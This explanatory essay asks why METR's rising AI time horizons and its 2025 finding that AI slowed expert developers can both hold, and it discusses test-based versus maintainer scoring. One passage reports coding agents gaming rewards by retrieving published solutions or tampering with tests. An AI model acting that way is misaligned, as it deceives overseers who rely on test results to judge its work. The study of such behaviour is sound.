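# METR's rising AI time horizons and its 2025 developer slowdown study: can both be right?

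## What did METR's two studies find, and why do they seem to conflict?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what risks follow. In 2025 it published two studies of AI and software work. For the March study, researchers timed people on a set of tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. They found that the length of task the best systems could finish had been doubling about every seven months. The July study was a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Several researchers worked on both studies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best result in the March study, was also among the models the programmers used most.

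### Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

Scores on ordinary AI benchmarks are hard to interpret. If a model gets 70% on one test and 40% on another, we still can't tell whether it is good at useful work. Strong models also soon reach the top of most tests, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a common unit.

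METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. The longest take a working day or more. Skilled people did most of the tasks under timed conditions, making more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

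AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The scoring was algorithmic, meaning that an automatic check decided whether each attempt had succeeded. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

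In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the longest of the 13 models in the study. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. These two figures determine the curve relating task length to success rate, which implies a success rate of roughly two-thirds on a half-hour task and roughly one-third on a two-hour task.

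Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by regressing the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date, from 2019 to early 2025. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon because a task set with many tasks that are easy for AI would raise every model's horizon but hardly change the slope.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. METR explains this on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current figures, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours,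 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but that the original assumption holds fairly well outside that range. This is somewhat reassuring about a one-hour horizon, but less so about a 15-minute one. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, adds that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks.

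The broad finding still holds. By early 2025, an AI agent could pass the automatic check about half the time on self-contained software tasks that took a skilled newcomer an hour.

### The randomized trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people use AI tools in their actual jobs. The 16 developers in the study regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 saved changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, on average.

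Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project, submitted for review). AI can inflate both counts without anyone getting more done.

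When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the remaining tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. For every task, they submitted a pull request, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had worked before and after review. METR paid them $150 an hour. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but that was true with or without AI. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

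To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is noise. (This β is unrelated to the one in the horizon formula.) On a logarithmic scale, a percentage change becomes a step of fixed size, so β measures the proportional effect of allowing AI, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. The equation includes F to account for difficulty. The forecast predicts completion times well, and the coin flip cannot have influenced it because the developer made it before the flip.

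In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. But by chance those tasks were slightly harder, with an average forecast time without AI of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other tasks. The regression adjusts for this difference and puts the slowdown at 19%. The main chart in Becker and colleagues' paper shows a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their completion times by 24%. Outside experts who had read a detailed description of the design predicted larger reductions, with 34 economists averaging 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists 38%. After doing the work, the developers still estimated that AI had reduced their completion times by 20%, even though it had slowed them down.

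The developers were wrong about whether AI helped overall, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also tell which tasks suited AI better, as there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

In an essay on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) calls this misjudgement the more robust of the two findings. The interval for the measured effect supports this, since one end is close to zero but the whole interval is far from −20%. METR considered basing its main chart on the misjudgement alone. It kept the slowdown in the title because it was confident in the measurement and thought a real effect should be stated clearly, especially one somewhat in tension with its own work on time horizons.

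### How well the slowdown holds up

The study had only sixteen developers. Becker and colleagues computed their interval with the task as the unit because they randomized each task separately. Accounting for similarities among each developer's tasks gives similar results, but resampling developers and then their tasks gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the original interval starts at +2%, even a small widening could make it include zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. These results suggest that a slowdown in this group is likely, that its size is poorly known, and that the time savings of nearly 40% the experts expected can be ruled out.

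Many critics suspected that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Nearly all (93%) had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each of them a live training session and sent tips during the trial. Developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed about as much as those without, and excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks per developer made no meaningful difference. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having misstated their experience, which was over 100 hours. Counting both brings the estimated effect for heavy users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show how much long practice helps, so the objection is weaker but not ruled out.

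The developers also reported their own hours, and someone who enjoys working with AI may misjudge the time. But they usually recorded their screens too. On the tasks with usable recordings, the estimated slowdown is 25% using video length and 24% using self-reported time, so self-reporting is not the source of the result. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so Becker and colleagues had to fill in the missing review time. Even when they made the deliberately absurd assumption that review took an extra hour in one condition and no extra time in the other, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

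Other checks came out much the same way:

- Developers broke the no-AI rule in 3 of 54 recordings that the researchers examined.
- They left AI unused in only about 16% of the examined recordings where they could have used it.
- Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, the change was +21%.

Some doubts are harder to answer. Developers can't be blinded to whether they are using AI, and several said that being in an experiment led them to use it more than was sensible. They also chose the order of their tasks after random assignment, so they might have done the no-AI ones while fresh. None reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out. Developers may also have done more than the task required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and the developers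 who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others.

Another possible problem is selection, because developers who depend on AI have good reason to avoid a study that takes it away half the time. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025, and it later became the main reason METR (2026) judged the follow-up trial's data unreliable.

Critics are right that these projects were unusual, but that only limits how far the result generalizes. Few programmers know a million lines of code as well as these developers did, and few projects are as strict about what they accept. Becker and colleagues agree, and write that their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also caution against concluding that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it fails to help in other occupations, that better use of the same tools could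 not have helped even here, or that future models will not. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

Even with these limitations, the slowdown study is a credible measurement of a narrow setting. Its result is hard to reconcile with the time-horizon result because both studies included the same model and tasks of about the same length.

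### The conflict as an argument

METR's researchers noticed the problem themselves. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), published a month after the trial, they set Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour beside a slowdown on a collection that includes many hour-long tasks. Spelled out, the reasoning that makes these two facts look incompatible goes like this:

1. Working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.
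2. Many of the tasks in the trial took about an hour, and the developers could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet on them.
3. Someone who can hand over a task with an even chance of getting it back finished will save time on average.
4. So the developers should have been faster with AI.

They were slower, so something in the argument has to give.

Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes alone, and trying the AI first takes c minutes of the developer's time and succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the developer starts again from nothing. The expected time is then c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T whenever c is less than pT. For an hour-long task with an even chance of success, trying the AI saves time on average if it takes less than half an hour of the developer's time.

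The average task in the trial was longer than that, about two hours, and the fitted curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet only about a one-in-three chance of success at that length. Even so, using the AI should save time. If each attempt took ten minutes, the expected time would be 90 minutes instead of 120, a change of −25%, which is almost exactly what the developers forecast. For the same formula to give +19%, an attempt would have to take more than an hour of the developer's time, or the chance of success would have to be far below one in three. If the AI never succeeded, about 23 wasted minutes per task would produce the same slowdown.

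The argument has a wide margin, so small measurement errors in either study would not explain the conflict. The problem is more likely to be in its assumptions. The first is that a project would accept any work that passes an automatic check, but the check may cover only part of what the project requires. The second is that an hour means the same thing in both studies, but the people METR timed for the horizons were new to their tasks, while the people in the trial knew their projects intimately. The third is that writing instructions, waiting, reading the output and discovering that it is wrong take only a modest amount of time. The fourth is that developers notice when AI is not helping and stop using it. They were free to stop on every task, which should have kept any average slowdown small, but they had no reason to stop if they believed AI was saving them 20% of their time.

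The two studies also tested different things. In the horizon study, an agent worked alone from start to finish. In the trial, developers worked with AI, and they used Cursor's agent on only 55% of the AI-allowed tasks. An agent's success rate when working alone does not translate directly into the time a developer saves by working with AI.

When METR announced the trial, it offered three hypotheses to reconcile the result with impressive benchmark scores and the many reports from people who find AI useful. The trial might understate what AI can do because of a flaw in its method or something unusual about its setting. The benchmarks and reports might overstate it, because benchmarks count some unusable work as success and people misjudge their own speed, as these developers did. Or each kind of evidence might be right about its own setting, with AI doing well on self-contained tasks that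 a program can check and badly on work that depends on long familiarity and high standards.

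## How much of the gap comes from scoring AI work by automated tests?

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, is an example of what automated tests check. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request a person wrote to resolve it. An AI agent sees the report or request and the code as it stood before the pull request, but not the tests, which come from that pull request. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others already pass and should keep passing. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

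Algorithmic scoring grades work with automated tests. Its main advantage is that anyone can rerun it on a new model within hours. Holistic scoring measures whether the whole piece of work is usable, including its tests, documentation, style and code quality. For an open-source project, the natural standard is whether a pull request is mergeable, meaning that the maintainers (the developers who decide what the project accepts) would merge it without substantial further work. Someone who knows the field has to read the code to judge this, and two such people may disagree.

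METR's time horizons come from algorithmic scoring, whereas the developers in the trial had to satisfy human reviewers, which is a holistic standard.

### Why training might widen the difference

Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a pass. Two passing attempts earn the same reward, even if one is tidy and the other is barely readable. Documentation earns no reward because the tests don't check it.

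Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that tests check only a small part of what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two because the model learns to exploit whatever the tests don't check. In extreme cases in the team's experiments, agents retrieved the published solution or tampered with the tests. On three versions of SWE-bench, the team's agent had a "hacked" solve rate of about 29% and a clean rate of 40%. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the hacked rate fell below 1% and the clean rate rose to 61%.

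Ordinary sloppiness is harder to catch than cheating. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can make repeated mistakes, recover, and still get full marks, while one that works methodically but slips at the end gets none. They had a second language model judge each step against criteria written by people, and used its choices to build the training examples. The resulting model passed more tests than one trained on examples selected by tests alone. The criteria concern how the agent works, such as whether it reproduces a bug before fixing it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same method would improve documentation or style.

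Neither paper measures whether training on tests has widened the gap between passing and mergeable work, and it may not have. When METR's staff read agents' pull requests, they saw decent though incomplete progress on the requirements that tests don't cover, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the core ones, but from a lower starting point.

### What happened when METR read the code

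METR compared the two kinds of scoring in August 2025, using 18 tasks from two of the trial's own projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks alone, as a basic agent.

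The agent passed all of the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. This excludes several runs in which it found the human solution on GitHub. The result is close to the roughly 43% that the horizon study's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives for a 78-minute task. The comparison is loose because people who knew the projects set the task times here, while newcomers set them in the horizon study. METR still takes it as substantial evidence that the core programming in these projects was no harder for the model than the horizon tasks were.

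METR's staff then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 by hand. None was mergeable. They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
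| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Linting is automatic checking for style errors and likely mistakes. The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed no documentation. Every attempt had at least three of the five failures, and three attempts had all five.

One attempt that passed had problems the tests missed. Claude wrote a function for the stdlib-js project that slices a string by grapheme clusters, the units a reader sees as single characters. A family emoji, for example, is one cluster stored as several joined symbols, which ordinary slicing can split. The function passed all 26 of the maintainers' test cases, which included empty strings, negative positions, Hindi text and emoji with different skin tones, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, ignored the project's existing function for counting clusters, and added redundant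 type checks. The pull request also fell short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

The contrast between 38% and zero is less solid than it looks, because only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests and could reveal a difference between the two kinds of scoring. Even if half of all test-passing work were mergeable, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time. The table gives somewhat better evidence that passing the tests indicated little about the work beyond core functionality, since other kinds of failure were about as common in the attempts that passed as in those that did not.

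### Could unmergeable work explain the slowdown?

If developers throw away every AI attempt that isn't mergeable, and none are, then using AI must slow them down, because all the time they spent on it is wasted.

But most of these attempts were worth repairing. METR estimated that making them mergeable would take a person 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. An attempt could fail the tests because of a small omission. In one hypothesis task, the agent handled a new kind of type definition correctly but ignored any custom rule that the user had registered for it. METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes.

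These estimates allow a rough calculation, which is not METR's own. Suppose a developer hands the whole task to AI, spends c minutes prompting, waiting and reviewing, and then spends r minutes on repairs. The task takes c + r minutes, compared with 78 minutes without AI. A 19% slowdown means a total of about 93 minutes.

| What the developer does with the attempt | Repair or rework (r) | AI saves time if c is below | c needed for +19% |
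|---|---|---|---|
| Discards it and starts again | 78 min | 0 min | 15 min |
| Repairs it (average attempt) | 42 min | 36 min | 51 min |
| Repairs it (attempt that passed the tests) | 26 min | 52 min | 67 min |

With the average repair time, delegating a job that takes 78 minutes by hand saves time unless prompting, waiting and reviewing take more than 36 minutes. They would have to take about 51 minutes to produce the slowdown in the trial. The scoring difference removes much of the expected benefit of AI, but it doesn't by itself make developers slower. To end up slower, they must also have spent a lot of time managing the AI, discarded work they could have repaired, or found repairs much slower than METR guessed.

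The last possibility is serious. METR calls its repair times very rough and subjective. Its staff estimated them by comparing each attempt with the finished human solution, but a developer who doesn't have that solution must first work out what is wrong. If repairs took 65 minutes on average, delegating would save time only if overhead stayed under 13 minutes. The calculation also assumes that developers hand over whole tasks, whereas those in the trial could give the AI small pieces, correct it halfway, or keep one useful function and write the rest themselves.

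### A larger test with real maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study that fixed several weaknesses of the first. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code, although they may sometimes have guessed.

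Reviewing is noisy, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human pull requests that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without this step, a reader might blame AI for rejections that careful human work also receives.

After the adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the work that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a pull request as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores again roughly halved.

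Some conditions favoured the AI. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common failure in the August study, and removed the agents' leftover debugging files. The tasks were also much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. This may partly explain why the maintainers accepted some of the AI's work when METR's staff had accepted none in August.

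Maintainers also rejected pull requests for reasons other than style. Some broke other parts of the project, and others failed to solve the original problem even though every test passed. Such failures of core functionality were more common with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with its predecessor. Test results can therefore overstate even how well the code works, which is what tests are meant to check.

METR also calculated time horizons from the two sets of scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 31 minutes when scored by the tests and 6 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50 and 8 minutes. Few SWE-bench tasks are long, so these estimates involve extrapolation, and METR trusts only the finding that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount. That finding still undermines the argument that the time horizons and the slowdown conflict,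 because the argument relies on treating work that passes the tests as finished. METR itself says only that the result perhaps makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

The study offers weaker evidence on whether usable work is improving more slowly than test scores. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn.

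The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicts the approval rates better than a rising one. Five models with wide error bars are too little data to support that, since the noise could easily hide a modest improvement. The reasons for rejection also suggest some progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

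### Did the studies treat the agents fairly?

Both of METR's scoring studies used mature projects with high standards, so they are weaker evidence about prototypes or internal scripts, which may need little documentation and few tests. This limitation matters much less for explaining the slowdown, because the August study's tasks came from projects in the trial.

Another complaint is that METR used a basic agent and spent only a few hours on its instructions. In the August study, METR instructed the agent to run the project's formatting checks but did not mention the project's documentation. METR agrees that better prompts and tools could close some of the gap, and says neither study shows a limit on what the models can do.

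A newer benchmark gives agents more help. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging. Its authors work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Each prompt includes the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. According to Epoch AI's outside description, *FrontierCode 1.1*, the programs that run the models include full commercial agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex. An attempt scores zero if it fails any requirement that would block a merge, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points.

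In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 52% on the full set and 13% on the 50 hardest tasks. One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to where warnings currently go. The output is identical today, but the message would be split in two if a maintainer later sent warnings somewhere else. Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version with larger tasks, with 45.5% in October. These figures suggest that stating the rules and supplying better tools is not enough to remove the problem, though they don't estimate how often everyday AI work is mergeable, because Cognition chose difficult tasks.

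METR's agents also had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise their pull requests after review. An agent might well add missing documentation if someone asked for it. But in the trial, a developer had to notice the omission, ask for the change and check the result, all of which counted as working time. Revision can also continue after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work, and the agent that wrote the original pull request supplied about 70% of the fixes to that work.

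Tests can also reject good work. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that nobody had asked for. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, judged about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

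Overly strict tests did not create the differences that METR found. In the August study, human review found that every attempt that failed the tests also had faulty core functionality. In the March study, maintainers reviewed failed attempts on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Those tasks were a small, non-random sample, but correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results. Where tests do reject good work, agents are better at core programming than their scores indicate, which makes the developers' slowdown harder to explain.

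## Why can AI that passes hour-long tasks slow an expert down?

The difference in scoring can't explain the slowdown on its own, but three other things could contribute. Experts may need far less time for tasks in their own projects than the benchmark's human times suggest. Trying the AI takes time even when it fails, and developers may keep using it when it doesn't save them time.

### An hour for a newcomer and an hour for a maintainer

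The benchmark's human times come from skilled people who are new to a project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with a project matters, using real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. They recorded how long the maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt four of the same issues.

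| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that fails on a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 |
| Half of a two-part issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 |

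The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the one with the lowest ratio submitted work that still needed changes before merging. If these ratios held everywhere, a one-hour horizon would correspond to only about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. Based on its fitted curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have a 3% to 9% chance of success on a two-hour job from the trial, and a ten-minute attempt would save almost no time at best. That would explain much of the slowdown.

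AI results on these issues seem to support the conversion. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. The comments took a maintainer five minutes, but the models failed to add them properly in about 30 attempts.

The August 2025 scoring study is strong evidence against this explanation. In that study, the agent passed the tests on 38% of issues that took maintainers 1.3 hours on average. If a maintainer's hour were worth 5 to 18 contractor hours, the time-horizon curve would predict a pass rate of 4% to 13%, which is below the observed rate's confidence interval of 19% to 57%. METR suggests in a footnote that these issues should be easier than the benchmark tasks because maintainers, not contractors, set the times, but this seems backwards. An issue that takes a maintainer 1.3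 hours would take a contractor longer, so the 38% pass rate, if anything, understates how well the agent did.

The conversion may fail because a newcomer's handicap is closer to a fixed amount of extra time than a multiplier. In the table, the ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes, averaging 80. Finding your way around an unfamiliar project could easily take that long, however small the fix. Adding 80 minutes to a 78-minute issue gives 158 minutes of contractor time, for which the curve gives a 27% pass rate, well inside the interval. On a job that takes a maintainer two hours, the same 80 minutes would mean a contractor takes less than twice as long.

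This calculation is not METR's and uses only four issues, but a small check on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with it. Annotators had estimated that four tasks would each take under 15 minutes for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting familiar with the code. They took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two other tasks, estimated at one to four hours, took the contractors two to three hours, as expected. A project with a million lines of code might still take much longer to learn than METR's.

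Newcomers and AI models also struggle with different things. Contractors got stuck on questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data), whereas the models handled the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. Maintainers also scored the work on METR's own issues as they would a pull request, while the 38% figure is based only on tests, so stricter scoring probably explains some of the models' poor results on METR's issues. The converted horizon of 3 to 12 minutes lies entirely within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI.

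The August study may understate the value of project knowledge, since 15 of its 18 issues came from stdlib-js, where an issue often links to a similar function that the agent can imitate. METR also chose only issues whose human solutions included tests, and such issues may be unusually clear. Even so, it seems unlikely that these models were 5 to 18 times worse in the trial's projects than their horizons suggest.

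Project knowledge also matters because it makes the human faster. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task before starting it. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on more familiar tasks and on those that needed little reference material. They consider this moderate evidence. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

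### The cost of checking

The simple model used earlier, in which the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, shows why a faster human gets less out of the same AI. The AI helps only if its chance of success, p, is greater than c/T, the time spent prompting and reviewing as a share of the time the task takes by hand. If prompting and reviewing take 40% as long as the task itself, the results are:

| Chance of success (p) | Expected time | Change in completion time |
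|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1T | +10% |
| 0.6 | 0.8T | −20% |
| 0.9 | 0.5T | −50% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the trial. In this example, an AI can go from never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time and still slow people down. Further improvement then makes them faster. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 requires a horizon about three and a half times as long, which takes roughly a year if the horizon doubles every seven months. The example assumes that c stays the same and that work that passes the tests is usable, which it often isn't.

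Now suppose that trying the AI on a task takes 24 minutes and succeeds 30% of the time. On average, a newcomer who would need two hours without it saves 10% of that time, while an expert who would need one hour for the same task takes 10% longer.

Experts also check work faster, but probably not by enough to offset how much faster they do the work themselves. When Kwa and colleagues had people score the attempts at METR's own issues, contractors averaged 8 minutes per attempt and maintainers averaged 3.5. So the contractors took a little over twice as long to check the work, but 5 to 18 times as long to do it. If that holds more widely, checking takes up a larger share of the time AI could save an expert.

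In 44 of the trial's screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If a two-hour job slows to 143 minutes, that 13% is about 19 minutes. The other 124 minutes include writing prompts, and without that the remaining work would take hardly less than the 120 minutes the job takes without AI. By this rough estimate, the AI replaced very little of the developers' own work. The recordings may also understate the time AI added, because debugging code that the AI wrote can look like ordinary debugging.

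Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. This acceptance rate is not an estimate of p, since a suggestion may be only a small part of a task and accepting it doesn't complete the task. All the developers said they needed to modify AI code, 75% said they read every line of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then undid everything and wrote the solution by hand.

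The model omits factors that would make AI look less useful, and some that would make it look more useful. METR points out that an AI that needs half as much human intervention may not halve the work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, since a mistake would be damaging or hard to spot. On the other hand, a failed attempt can leave useful code behind, and in METR's later trial, some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, so they did not lose all the waiting time.

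### Why didn't the developers stop using it?

The developers didn't have to use AI, and someone who used it only when p was greater than c/T would not be slower on average. So the developers must have misjudged when AI would help, or accepted slower work in exchange for something else.

The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is good evidence that they misjudged its usefulness. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they thought it was worth using on many tasks where it wasn't.

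The developers may also have preferred working with AI. One said it "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think they did so partly because it had some real value, not only because they mistakenly believed it made them faster. But people who think a tool saves them a fifth of their time would keep it for that reason alone. Knowingly giving up speed for comfort also wouldn't explain why the developers thought they were faster.

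Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. The five likely contributors fit the model fairly well:

| Likely contributor | Main evidence | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Forecasts and later estimates of a speedup | Developers use AI when p is below c/T |
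| Familiarity with the project | Larger slowdown on familiar tasks | Lower T |
| Large, complex projects | Developers' reports of stray edits and new errors | Lower p |
| Unreliable AI output | Low acceptance rate, frequent major changes | Lower p, higher c |
| Undocumented project knowledge | Developers' reports that AI missed it | Lower p, and lower T for the expert |

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The case for project size and undocumented knowledge rests on interviews and notes, and the comparisons between groups of tasks are too small to be conclusive. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. Time spent on changes after review, one of the unclear factors, might matter more than its place in the list suggests. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on these changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could be chance, but if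 it is real, the extra six minutes are about a quarter of the slowdown on a two-hour job.

Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, described running into these problems while working on jsdom, a project of just over a million lines that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. He is its only active maintainer, and he was allowed to use AI on nine of his 19 tasks. When he asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests, it ignored conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He kept checking its work and refining the prompt until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong and he would have to restart it.

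The models were also bad at implementing web standards, apparently because they relied on outdated versions from their training instead of reading the current text. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to add a constant that doesn't exist in the standard, and defended it when he objected. Agents got stuck in loops on jobs as simple as sorting filenames. On the tasks without AI, he wrote code he already understood well.

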